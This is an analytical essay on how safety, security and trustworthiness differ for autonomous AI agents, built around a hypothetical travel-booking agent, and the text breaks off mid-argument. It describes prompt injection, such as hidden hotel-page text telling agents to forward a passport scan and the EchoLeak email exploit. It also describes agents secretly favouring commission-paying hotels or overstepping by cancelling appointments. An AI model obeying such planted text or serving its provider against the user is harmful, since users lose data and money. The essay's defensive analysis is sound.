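# Trustworthiness, Safety and Security as Distinct Properties of Autonomous AI Agents

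## What do safety, security, trust and trustworthiness mean?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, an account or a payment service. Companies, regulators and users want such agents to be safe, secure and trustworthy, and they often use the three words together, although none has a settled meaning. Safety engineering developed through work on aircraft, reactors and weapons, and computer security through work on protecting military secrets and bank records. "Trustworthy" had a technical meaning in computer security decades before anyone applied it to AI.

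Suppose a user asks her travel-booking agent to get her to a three-day conference in Lisbon for no more than 900 euros. The agent can read and send her email, read and change her calendar, and pay with her card. It finds the conference dates in an old email thread, checks them against her calendar, compares flights and hotels in a browser, pays, and files the confirmations. The agent's authority is the set of actions she has permitted, some explicitly and others by implication, such as opening the airline's website. She watches almost none of this, and the agent has already paid by the time she looks.

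### Safety and security

Safety means keeping harm to people and their surroundings acceptably low. Security means protecting a system and what it holds against deliberate attack. Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both. In *Safety Versus Security*, Clements and StJohn-Green describe a nuclear security briefing written in English for Spanish-speaking managers with a background in nuclear safety. Nobody noticed until the dry run that the translation had merged the two subjects. Chinese *anquan* also covers both, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes keeping that word for safety and using *anbao* for security. English has two words, but Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) found in *The SEMA referential framework* that the meanings of both vary considerably between contexts.

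One common way to separate safety from security is by cause. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) associates safety with unintentional harm, such as accidental failures, and security with intentional harm, such as attacks and unauthorized access. It is a safety problem if the travel agent reads "5/6" as 6 May when the organisers meant 5 June, and books the wrong month. A hidden line on a hotel's web page that instructs any visiting agent to forward the traveller's passport scan to a stranger is a security problem. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

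The other way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. Clements and StJohn-Green repeat a slogan that they credit to the software engineer Barry Boehm, in which safety means that "the system must not harm the world" and security means that the world must not harm the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call this the classical sense of the two words among engineers of critical systems. They also warn that AI researchers use "safety" for a wide range of harms, so an AI developer's safety team may work on problems that an avionics engineer would call security.

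The direction test and the cause test agree often enough that people treat them as one, but they sometimes give opposite results. If a flood in a data centre wipes the agent's stored bookings, the world has harmed the system and nobody intended it, so this is a security problem by the direction test and a safety problem by the cause test. If the user has the agent send a hotel chain a stream of invented complaints to get refunds, the system is harming the world and the harm is deliberate. That makes it a safety problem by the direction test and a security problem by the cause test.

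Prompt injection is awkward in another way, because it starts as a security failure and ends in a safety harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes how an adversary compromises some security property, the system then behaves abnormally, and users or their assets are harmed. The textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* (2007) gives an older example, in which British hospitals send X-rays to the operating theatre through a server in a distant town, so an attack that merely knocks the server offline might kill a patient. A safety mechanism can also give attackers a new means of attack, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* points out. If the travel agent cancels every booking whenever it detects fraud on the card, anyone who can fake the signs of fraud can strand the traveller.

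In 1992, Burns, McDermid and Dobson instead distinguished security from safety by the kind of harm. On their definition, which *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) quotes, a service is security-critical if its behaviour could cause "relative harm" but never "absolute harm" to the resources an enterprise is responsible for. Absolute harm falls under safety. On a plain reading, a leaked itinerary does relative harm because it injures nobody by itself but gives a burglar an advantage over the traveller by revealing when her flat is empty. The other two tests miss this kind of harm from leaked secrets. The definition works less well for a hacked medical pump, where an attacker does absolute harm directly.

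The choice of definition matters less than the difference between how safety and security are analysed. Clements and StJohn-Green explain that safety analysis generally assumes the system matches its design documents and works out how likely its parts are to fail. An attacker changes the system. He can also make all the backup pumps in a plant fail at the same moment, which a safety analyst would have dismissed as improbable, and no one can put a defensible probability on his deciding to try. Similarly, tests showing that the travel agent misreads one date in a thousand can help forecast how often it will misread dates, but not how often it will encounter planted text, because that depends on who finds planting it worthwhile.

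### Trust as an attitude, trustworthiness as a property

Trust is a person's attitude of depending on another party when they could lose something if that party fails. Trustworthiness is the property of the trusted party that makes this dependence well placed. A questionnaire can measure how much people trust the travel agent but not whether it deserves their trust, since satisfied customers may all be wrong about what happens to their passport scans.

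Two further terms connect the attitude to the property. Justified trust rests on good evidence of trustworthiness for the task at hand. Calibrated trust has a strength that matches how well the system performs that task. Usually they go together, but a traveller who relies on the agent exactly as much as it deserves, because a friend liked the logo, has calibrated trust with no justification behind it. (Philosophers dispute whether software can be an object of trust in the full sense at all.)

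Engineers have tried to define trust without reference to feelings. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "accepted dependence", meaning that one system depends on another and someone judges that level of dependence acceptable. The judgement may be explicit, even contractual, but it may also be unthinking, or unwilling when there is no alternative. The paper suggests gauging trust by how little provision the depending party has made for the other's failures. By that measure, a traveller who gives an agent a card with a 10,000-euro limit and lets it buy non-refundable tickets trusts it more than a colleague who loads 900 euros onto a prepaid card and insists on free cancellation, even if she is nervous about the agent and he is fond of it.

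This is a useful correction to surveys of how people feel about AI, but it leaves out trust as a user's attitude. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, notes that when trust means a user's willingness to risk time, money and personal data on a website, the subject is user psychology, and he thinks the word is natural there. He objects to how computer security has used it.

### "Trusted" components and trustworthy ones

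In computer security, a "trusted" component is one that can compromise your security. Gollmann traces this usage to the 1970s and the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules for who may read and write classified files, in which "trusted subjects" were exempt from the mandatory rules. In 1985, the US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria defined a "trusted computing base" as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy, meaning its rules about what must and must not happen. Everyone had to rely on those parts, and if one failed, the policy could fail too. Engineers in the 1980s reserved "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not fail in this way.

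*What Is Security Engineering?* illustrates the difference between trust and trustworthiness with the example of a US National Security Agency employee who sells cryptographic keys to a Chinese diplomat without authorization. The employee is "trusted but not trustworthy". The chapter adopts the agency's definitions, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail.

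That last definition makes trustworthiness a fact about the component, whereas the usage Gollmann describes also requires reasons to believe that fact. Suppose an AI travel agent would never leak a passport, but the company behind it has published nothing about it and let nobody test it. The agent is trustworthy by the agency's definition but not by the other. This disagreement over whether the definition should require evidence recurs in every later attempt to define trustworthy AI.

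In the older usage, the travel agent becomes "trusted" when the user connects her email and her card, and more trusted with each new permission. The word implies no approval of the agent. A stranger's agent with no access to her accounts is not trusted in this sense, because it is in no position to harm her. A designer can therefore improve the system by making the agent *less* trusted, for instance by having the bank refuse any payment above 900 euros, whatever the agent requests.

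These terms have not been used consistently. Java programmers began calling code "trusted" when it ran with many privileges, which fits the original sense but sounds like a recommendation. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defined "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehaviour. It then described them as the basis for reporting on a platform's trustworthiness, which Gollmann complains destroys the careful distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy". *What Is Security Engineering?* lists rival definitions of a trusted system, including one "which won't get me fired if it gets hacked on my watch". Gollmann advises dropping the word wherever a more precise one exists. That is surely right for access rights and cryptographic keys, but it is harder to accept for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, because the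 user is deciding whether to depend on it, and "access control" does not describe that decision.

### Dependability

Avižienis and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to fit all these properties into one framework. Their central term is dependability, which they define as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Because every real system fails sometimes, they add the criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes, and security adds a sixth, confidentiality.

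| Attribute | Definition in Avižienis and colleagues | A lapse by the travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | It is offline on the night an airline cancels the flight home |
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | It books nine trips correctly and puts the tenth in the wrong month |
| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | It routes a dissident through a country that will arrest her |
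| Integrity | absence of improper alterations to the system | Someone raises the stored spending cap |
| Maintainability | ability to undergo modifications and repairs | An airline redesigns its site and nobody can mend the booking step without breaking others |
| Confidentiality | absence of unauthorized disclosure of information | The passport scan reaches a stranger |

In this scheme, security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, all understood in terms of authorization. The system is available only for authorized actions, and the "improper" alterations that integrity rules out are unauthorized ones. Safety is a single attribute of dependability. Reliability, or how consistently a system does its task correctly, is part of neither. An agent that books travel could therefore meet every safety and security requirement on the list and still book one trip in ten for the wrong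 month.

The taxonomy also breaks a failure into stages. A *fault* is the cause, an *error* is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, and a *failure* occurs when the service the user receives departs from correct service. An external fault can usually do damage only if there is a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. In the passport case, the vulnerability is the agent's inability to distinguish text it should only read from text it should obey. The hotel's hidden line is the external, malicious fault. The error is the extra step, "send passport", in the agent's plan, and the failure occurs when the agent sends the email. There is time to intervene between the error and the failure, for example by checking outgoing attachments.

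Avižienis and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness, dependability, survivability and high confidence are "essentially equivalent in their goals". On their account, trustworthiness is a new name for an old idea, and it is broader than safety and security combined because it also includes reliability and maintainability. That account is less obviously right for agents, which choose their own steps, than it was for telephone exchanges.

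*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) collected objections to an earlier version of this scheme. One is that the scheme decides whether a failure is catastrophic by comparing the damage with the benefit of normal service, while safety engineers consider only how severe the damage is. The 2004 paper kept the comparison. It gives sensible enough results for the travel agent (a wasted hotel night costs about as much as a good booking is worth, while a stolen identity does far more damage), but it also implies that a very valuable service may do more harm before its failure counts as catastrophic, which a safety engineer would not accept.

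Rushby's other, deeper objection is that if failure means departing from the required service, a system that meets its requirements cannot fail, yet it may be unsafe because the requirements were wrong. He cites a study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft in which testers found 197 potentially significant or catastrophic faults, of which three were coding errors and the other 194 were in the specifications. Thirty years later, Bloomfield and Rushby report the same of modern airliners. Investigators have traced no accident to software that departed from its safety requirements. The problems are in the requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Avižienis and colleagues partly answered the objection by counting it as a failure when the specification itself did not adequately describe what the system was for. The definition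 then covers faulty requirements, but people may learn of the failure only after it has happened.

A system can also be safe but unreliable. Rushby describes a reactor protection program that first marks every reading as dangerous and clears each one only after checking it. If the program stalls halfway, the plant shuts down needlessly, which makes the program unreliable but not unsafe. A travel-booking agent built on the same principle would keep payment blocked on each task until the dates, price and traveller's name had all passed a check, so it would miss some cheap fares.

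### Schneider's three conditions

The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) gave a shorter definition in a draft chapter on computer security. A trustworthy system does everything its users expect, does nothing they do not expect, and comes with "some compelling basis to believe that to be so". It must do so despite broken components, attacks, operator errors and the design flaws that all software contains. Security deals with attacks, so Schneider calls it "just one of the factors" in trustworthiness.

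**It does what users expect.** The travel agent must find the right dates, stay under 900 euros and produce a valid ticket in the right name. These are the easy expectations, because the user stated them or would have if asked. She also expects not to land at three in the morning or share a room, and she expects the agent to pick the hotel that suits her. If it picks a worse one at 240 euros a night because that hotel pays the agent's provider a commission, she is under budget and has been neither injured nor hacked, but she has not got what she asked for. The agent lacks loyalty, which means acting for the user's interests when the provider or a third party would gain from something else. Schneider does not mention loyalty, but "functionality users expect" is broad enough to include it.

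**It does nothing users do not expect.** If the cheapest flight leaves during a meeting, an agent might email the user's manager to move the meeting. No attacker is involved, and a safety engineer would record no harm, but the user never thought the agent would do this. Ordinary software verification is weak at catching such behavior. Rushby explains that it typically shows that each layer of a program does at least what the layer above requires, so a layer that also copies files to the wrong place can pass. One remedy he discusses is to forbid whatever the specification does not mention. That works for a reactor, but an agent is useful largely because nobody has to write out in advance everything it may do. A strict list of permitted actions would remove much of the reason for having an agent, while a loose list would allow the email to the manager.

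**There is a compelling basis to believe both.** Engineers call the evidence and argument for such a belief assurance. Avižienis and colleagues draw a related distinction between preventing and tolerating faults, which enables a system to deliver good service, and removing and forecasting faults, which gives people grounds for confidence that it can. For conventional critical systems, those grounds include explaining how the system works and showing that it meets its safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby consider both tasks difficult for AI, because developers lack strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in any particular instance.

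The traveller has her own experience instead, which Gollmann observes is how users come to trust complex technologies. A hundred good trips give her some evidence that the agent gets dates and prices right when nobody has tampered with the web pages, but very little about where her passport scan went or which hotels the agent passed over. The provider may know more, but if it doesn't share that evidence, she has only its word, and she has to decide whether to trust the company before she can decide whether to trust the agent.

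## Is trustworthiness more than safety and security together?

An agent that protects its user from harm and resists attackers already has much of what the user would want from it. Most frameworks for AI agents still treat trustworthiness as a broader property that includes safety and security. Some writers instead think it differs from safety in kind, while others think that for a machine it amounts to reliable and safe use. Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly they define "safety".

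### Trustworthiness as a composite

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, comes closest to defining trustworthiness as safety and security together. It calls a system trustworthy if people can count on it in actual use and within the rules that govern it. It says that this requires safety, security and "assurance practices", meaning testing, auditability and conformance with policy. The definition therefore also includes reliable behaviour and work that people do on the agent from outside. The paper adds that NVIDIA has broader taxonomies of trustworthiness for internal use.

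Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, build their survey on two dimensions, "Safety and Robustness" and "Privacy and System Security". They chose these because they matter most in high-risk deployments, so the survey is not evidence that trustworthiness consists only of these two things. They discuss value alignment, transparency, fairness and accountability as context, and write that trustworthiness "is not a single property".

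Safety and security make up a smaller share of trustworthiness in frameworks that list more properties. Mostafavi's *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists six dimensions and separates security from safety by cause. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other six. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) complain that people use "trustworthiness" to mean safety, helpfulness, or whatever an evaluation has left out. They propose five measurable properties instead.

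| Source | Parts of trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Safety; security; assurance practices |
| Qi and colleagues, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* | Safety and robustness; privacy and system security |
| Qi and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmark Islands* | Reliability; robustness; safety; social-ethical alignment; operational integrity |
| Mostafavi | Security; safety and operational robustness; privacy; explainability and verifiability; fairness; accountability |
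| NIST | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |

The lists differ more than the table suggests, because the same word covers different things in different rows. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, safety means respecting permission boundaries, for example by asking before making a payment. Resistance to prompt injection counts as robustness, and security has no heading. Ghosh and colleagues treat two agents secretly favouring each other's vendors as a safety problem, whereas Mostafavi puts collusion between agents under fairness. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) merges privacy and security into one dimension, and *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) replaces the usual headings with dependability, controllability and "alignability",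 which concerns values, goals and intentions. HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define and more important to get right* (2026) reports from a workshop on the subject that many researchers work from within one highly specialized dimension, which is one likely reason the lists don't converge.

A composite also needs a rule for combining its parts. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but it also tells organizations to balance the characteristics against each other and says that all seven rarely apply at once. These are different rules. Suppose one travel agent scores 0.9 for security and 0.4 for reliability, and another scores 0.65 for both. Their averages are the same, but the second agent is better by the weakest-characteristic rule. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* avoids a single all-purpose score and ranks one agent above another only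 if the first does at least as well on every property and better on at least one. Otherwise, it leaves the choice to whoever knows which properties matter in that deployment.

That seems the most honest way to run a composite, but it only works if the list is complete, and none of the five lists includes loyalty.

### Trustworthiness as something distinct from safety

In the Hindustan Times' *Safety in AI doesn't necessarily mean it's trustworthy*, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras in India, argues that a system can be "technically safe yet deeply untrustworthy". By safety he means preventing harm that the system directly causes, mostly through internal controls and tests. He includes security in it. He regards safety as a necessary foundation, and trust as a broader matter that takes in fairness, explainability, privacy, governance and social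 impact. (He mostly writes "trust", although he is describing the property and not the attitude.)

Ravindran claims that the same dimension means something different depending on whether the designer is aiming for safety or for trust. If an agent stores a traveller's passport scan, privacy for safety means encrypting the scan and keeping thieves out, while privacy for trust means that the traveller knows the agent has kept it, has agreed to this, and can have it deleted. An explanation for safety helps an engineer debug a diagnostic model, while one for trust lets a doctor check the diagnosis against her medical knowledge. For performance, the developer's own accuracy figures may satisfy the safety team, but Ravindran thinks trust requires independent auditors to confirm them.

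Some of Ravindran's other examples are weaker. He describes a diagnostic system that withstands doctored images but fails silently when a hospital with different patients and equipment starts using it. He classifies this as a trust problem, but patients would get wrong diagnoses, which safety engineers would call a safety failure. His credit-scoring model never sees an applicant's gender but infers it from her type of phone. That is unfair, but Ghosh and colleagues would classify it as a safety problem because they include biased outputs under safety. In both examples, the gap between safety and trust exists because Ravindran defines safety narrowly.

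The examples about consent, understandable explanations and outside verification still fall outside safety when safety is defined in the usual way. A traveller who can't find out what the agent does with her passport scan may have suffered no harm and no attack. These examples all concern what the person relying on the agent can know and control.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives another reason to think that trustworthiness is more than safety and security. He argues that a traditional system's trustworthiness depends on its behaviour, but that an agent's also depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions. Imagine two AI travel agents that book the same hotel beside a conference venue, one because the hotel is close and the other because it pays a commission. The traveller discovers the difference only on her next trip, when the second agent books a hotel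 on the far side of town because that one pays the commission.

Behavioural testing can do more about this than Sifakis suggests, because a tester can move the commission from one hotel to another and see whether the agent's choice moves with it. But he also sets conditions that no such test could verify. To have what he calls cognitive properties, an agent must act intentionally, understand the norms that govern it, answer for its actions and bear their consequences. Sifakis says people meet these conditions and current AI systems do not. If trustworthiness requires all of this, no AI agent today is trustworthy, however safe and secure it is.

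### Trustworthiness as reliable and safe use

Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, argues for a narrower idea of trustworthiness. In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, she complains that the EU AI Act, a US executive order, an Australian government framework and a United Nations initiative all promote trustworthy AI without defining trust. She thinks trust in AI systems, as in other machines, comes down to how reliably and safely people can use them for their intended purpose.

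The view that trustworthiness is just safety and security together has much in its favour. If a lift reaches the right floor every time and never drops, nobody also asks whether it is loyal, and there seems to be nothing left for "trustworthy" to describe. The view is also a useful defence against policy documents that list trustworthiness as an extra requirement without specifying what engineers should build.

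But everyone involved with a lift agrees on its purpose. The traveller intends her booking agent to get her a good trip for under 900 euros, and the agent's provider may intend it also to earn commissions. The 240-euro hotel is then a success for the provider, who would call the agent reliable, but a failure for the traveller. Assaad's definition gives the right answer if the user's purpose is the one that counts, but then "reliable" has to include taking the user's side against the provider, which lift inspections never have to test.

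Assaad also wants people to have the right amount of trust in AI, which requires them to be able to tell how well it works. She mentions that uptake of drones that can reach dangerous areas during fires has been slow because communities don't trust them. Even if those drones are reliable and safe, people still need a reason to believe it, and the definition doesn't supply one.

### Four travel agents

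Cases make the differences between these positions easier to see. Each row describes a version of the travel agent that has some of the desirable properties but lacks another.

| Case | What the agent does | Composite accounts | Ravindran | Assaad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but insecure | Makes no dangerous mistakes of its own, but obeys instructions hidden in web pages | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy, since security is part of safety | Untrustworthy, if "safely" covers attacks |
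| Secure but unsafe | Resists all tampering, but cancels a hospital appointment that clashes with the flight | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy |
| Safe and secure but disloyal | Picks the hotel that pays its provider a commission | Depends on the list | Untrustworthy | Depends on whose purpose counts |
| Safe and secure but impossible to check | Makes no errors, but keeps no records, and its provider admits no outside testers | Untrustworthy on most lists | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy |

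Nobody disagrees about the cancelled hospital appointment. It resembles an example from Ghosh and colleagues, in which a user says "Plan my day efficiently" and the agent deletes a doctor's appointment to optimize for productivity. No attacker was involved, so better security would not have helped.

The composite accounts classify the disloyal agent differently. Ghosh and colleagues would probably call it unsafe, because they list shopping agents with "hidden mutual incentives" among their examples of safety risks. The agent fares better under NIST's definitions. It endangers nobody's life, health or surroundings, and it lets in no unauthorized user, since the provider is entitled to run its own agent. NIST could still object, under "accountable and transparent", that the provider concealed the commission. If the provider discloses the commission deep in the terms of service, that objection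 is weaker, but the traveller still gets the worse hotel.

This case is realistic. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, warn that agents' purchasing decisions can be technically correct but "beneficial to sellers and platforms at users' expense". They also point out that delegation makes the problem harder to notice. Someone who has an agent book a hotel sees one confirmation and none of the alternatives she would have seen by comparing hotels herself.

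The agent that is impossible to check raises a different problem because, by assumption, nothing is wrong with it. Whether it counts as trustworthy depends on whether the definition requires evidence, as Schneider's third condition does. NIST takes an intermediate position. It includes transparency among the characteristics of trustworthiness because it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has the others, but it concedes that a transparent system may be inaccurate or insecure.

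Real agents are closer to this case than their users might expect. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* reports on the AI Agent Index, in which researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities examined what the developers of 30 agents disclose. Only four of the 30 had formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent. For 25, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 they gave no data from third-party tests. Leon Staufer, who led the latest update of the index, says that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. An undisclosed test result is different from an impossible check, but in both cases the traveller has no result to use.

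She could ask the agent why it chose a hotel. Mostafavi warns that a model's written reasoning may be a persuasive justification after the fact, with little connection to how the model made the choice. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi and colleagues add that such explanations can lead people to trust an agent too much. A misleading explanation may therefore leave her worse off than no explanation.

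### Is security necessary?

The safe but insecure agent may have an excellent record if nobody has ever planted a hidden instruction on a page it visits. Whether its insecurity matters depends on who can write what it reads. If it worked inside an airline and read only timetables written by the airline's own staff, a tendency to obey hidden text would hardly matter.

The traveller's agent reads web pages and email written by strangers. Mostafavi explains that this is worse for an agent than for ordinary software because conventional programs keep data apart from commands, while an agent receives both in natural language, so any text it retrieves may work as a command. The attacker also doesn't need much access. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email might expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

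Security is therefore necessary for trustworthiness when attackers are present. The agent's good record comes from a period when nobody was trying to misuse it, and the traveller has no reason to expect that to continue.

This claim needs two qualifications. First, nobody can offer perfect security, and if she refused to rely on anything less, she would have to give up email too. Second, the protection can come from outside the agent. Suppose her bank blocks any payment above 900 euros and her passport scan never leaves her phone. A hidden instruction could still ruin her trip, but it couldn't empty her account or expose her passport. She might reasonably depend on this arrangement even though she wouldn't depend on the agent alone. This is a good reason to attribute trustworthiness to the whole deployed system, including its tools and guardrails, rather than to the model by itself, as *Beyond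 Benchmark Islands* does.

### Could safety and security be enough?

An agent that declines every request is very safe and quite secure, but useless. Sifakis separates invariant goals, which an agent must respect at all times, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a bank balance positive, from transient goals, which it reaches and then sets aside, such as parking the car. Invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but don't produce progress. Safety and security are mostly invariant goals, so an agent can largely satisfy them and still fail to get a traveller to Lisbon.

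Safety and security are never quite enough for trustworthiness without reliability. They come closest in devices that exist only to prevent harm. A smoke alarm that fails to sound is unreliable and unsafe for the same reason, which may be why safety engineers sometimes talk as if safety were all that mattered.

It is harder to say whether safety, security and reliability together are enough, as Assaad's view implies if "safely" covers attacks. For some tasks they seem to be. Suppose an agent only pays the traveller's rent on the first of each month, in a fixed amount to a fixed account. It has no choices to make, so the provider can bias almost nothing in its own favour, and the traveller can check her bank statement to see whether it worked. Asking whether this agent is also loyal and transparent would add little, as it would for the lift.

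An agent booking a hotel chooses among hundreds of options by criteria that the traveller never fully stated, and she sees a confirmation for an acceptable room whether the agent chose well or badly. As an agent's discretion grows and its results become harder to judge, safety, security and reliability cover less of what makes it trustworthy. This will be the normal case, because companies sell agents mainly on their ability to use discretion without supervision.

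### What if "safety" covers everything?

One could object that this argument relies on an artificially narrow definition of safety. If the traveller would not accept a bad hotel at a high price, then an agent that books one for her has harmed her, and safety means preventing harm.

Ghosh and colleagues come close to this view. They define trustworthiness as a combination of safety and security, and they also use safety as an umbrella term for preventing or mitigating "unacceptable outcomes to people, organizations, or society", "whether accidental or adversarial". Prompt injection is then a safety problem because it leads to dangerous actions. A made-up number in a medical report and the colluding shopping agents are safety problems too. Part of the uncheckable case also fits, because safety in this sense includes security, and their definition of security includes non-repudiation, which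 requires traceable logs of what the agent did. After their examples, they say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably for the rest of the document.

People can define trustworthiness this broadly if they like, and a company that wants to prevent user harm has good reasons to avoid a split between two teams that leaves some hazards to neither. But a definition based on outcomes doesn't capture what is wrong with an agent that works faultlessly and permits no inspection, because that agent produces no unacceptable outcome. A determined defender could count the traveller's ignorance as an unacceptable outcome too, and the definition would then cover every case.

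A definition of "safety" that covered every kind of failure would be uninformative, because a person told that an agent is "safe" would still have to ask which failures somebody had looked for. Two kinds of failure differ in practice if evidence about one doesn't apply to the other, or if they need different repairs. If a company that has thoroughly tested for accidents and attacks still has to do different work to discover disloyalty, then trustworthiness is distinct from safety and security, even if people use one word for all three.

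Mostafavi gives each of the six dimensions its own verification method and its own control. For security, verification includes staging attacks on the agent, and controls include limiting its permissions and isolating the environment it runs in. For safety, verification includes checking that the agent never takes an irreversible action without a person's authorization, and controls include making actions reversible where possible. The table applies these methods and controls to the travel agent and adds the two cases that safety and security cover least well.

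| Failure | Evidence that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | Plant hidden instructions on test pages and see whether the agent obeys | Fewer permissions; an isolated environment |
| Unsafe action | Look through test runs for irreversible steps that nobody approved | Approval before such steps; a way to undo them |
| Disloyalty | Repeat the same trip with the commission moved to another hotel | End the commission, or stop it from affecting the choice |
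| Impossibility of checking | Ask an outsider to confirm the provider's claims | Reliable records, and access for auditors |

A method suited to one kind of failure can miss another. Testing the agent with hidden instructions won't expose the commission, because the provider is not an attacker and doesn't need to sneak anything past the agent. Requiring approval doesn't help either, because the traveller sees a decent hotel for 240 euros a night and a trip within budget, and approves it. A complete and truthful log would record that the agent booked this hotel, but not necessarily that it would have booked another one without the commission. Only a test that varies the commission, or a look at the provider's contracts, is likely to reveal that.

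When the problem is that nobody can check an agent, the remedy may not require changing the agent. Ravindran suggests that auditors could examine a proprietary model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor where they can run checks without the developer handing over the model. If the agent passes, the traveller now has good reason to rely on it, even though the agent is the same as before.

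It also matters who gathers the evidence. A provider faces an angry customer when its agent books the wrong month, and may face a regulator when the agent leaks passports, so its own testers have some reason to look for these failures. A hidden commission, however, earns the provider money as long as nobody finds it. Internal tests therefore provide some evidence about accidents and attacks, but very little about conflicts of interest. I think this supports Ravindran's demand for outside verification better than his own definition of safety does.

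Some experimental evidence supports keeping the properties apart. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi and colleagues ran 13 agent systems from seven model families through 100 scenarios and scored them separately on five properties. They found trade-offs between systems that a single total would have hidden, with one stronger on robustness and another on social-ethical alignment. Loyalty was not one of the five properties, so the result doesn't show how often safe and secure agents are disloyal. But it weakens the assumption that a good score on one property comes with good scores on the rest.

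Still, the argument from evidence and remedies could also split security into separate properties. Stolen passwords and prompt injection require different tests and repairs, yet both are usually called security problems. By the same reasoning, loyalty and openness to checking might be two more entries on a long list, with no single property called trustworthiness that unites them. The argument shows that a company can't infer either of them from safety and security tests, but it doesn't show that they belong together.

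## Can an AI agent be trusted, and what would justify it?

Loyalty and openness to checking would belong together if both helped make an agent worthy of trust. But many philosophers deny that people can trust an AI agent at all. They would say that a traveller relies on her AI booking agent as she relies on an alarm clock, without trusting it. If they are right, companies and regulators who ask for trustworthy agents should ask for something else.

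### Trust and mere reliance

To rely on something happening is to make plans that assume it will. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance with something added, and they use examples to work out what. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) quotes Katherine Hawley's example of a precious glass vase. If a friend is looking after the vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner may be just as upset, but it makes no sense to feel betrayed by a shelf.

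Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by goodwill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. When let down, people feel betrayed if they had counted on someone's goodwill, but only disappointed if they had counted on selfishness or habit. In her best-known example, which Viehoff (2023) retells in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, the people of Königsberg organised part of their day around Immanuel Kant's walk because he always took it at the same time. He wasn't walking for their benefit, so they relied on him without trusting him.

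Karen Jones added that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later gave up the goodwill account because "goodwill" had to cover so many good motives that it no longer meant much. Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Holton held that trusting someone means relying on her while treating her as a person responsible for her actions, and being ready to feel betrayed if she fails.

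Hawley leaves motives out of her account of trust. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but this isn't trust, because nobody has made a commitment to feed him. A commitment may be implicit or come with a role, and a trustworthy person has to act in accordance with it but need not be motivated by it.

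These accounts would exclude machines for different reasons. Baier and the early Jones exclude anything that can't care about anyone, and Holton excludes anything that isn't responsible for its actions. Hawley excludes anything that can't have a commitment, a test that is harder to apply to a machine. Each account also faces counterexamples. Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley is an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats, and he felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty. There is therefore no agreed definition of trust that would settle whether it extends to AI.

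### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it.

1. A person who trusts another party to do something is confident that it will, believes it is competent to, and is vulnerable if it doesn't.
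2. In genuine trust, she also expects the other party to act out of goodwill or because it ought to, and it can betray her.
3. AI can be competent, people can be confident in it, and they can be vulnerable to what it does.
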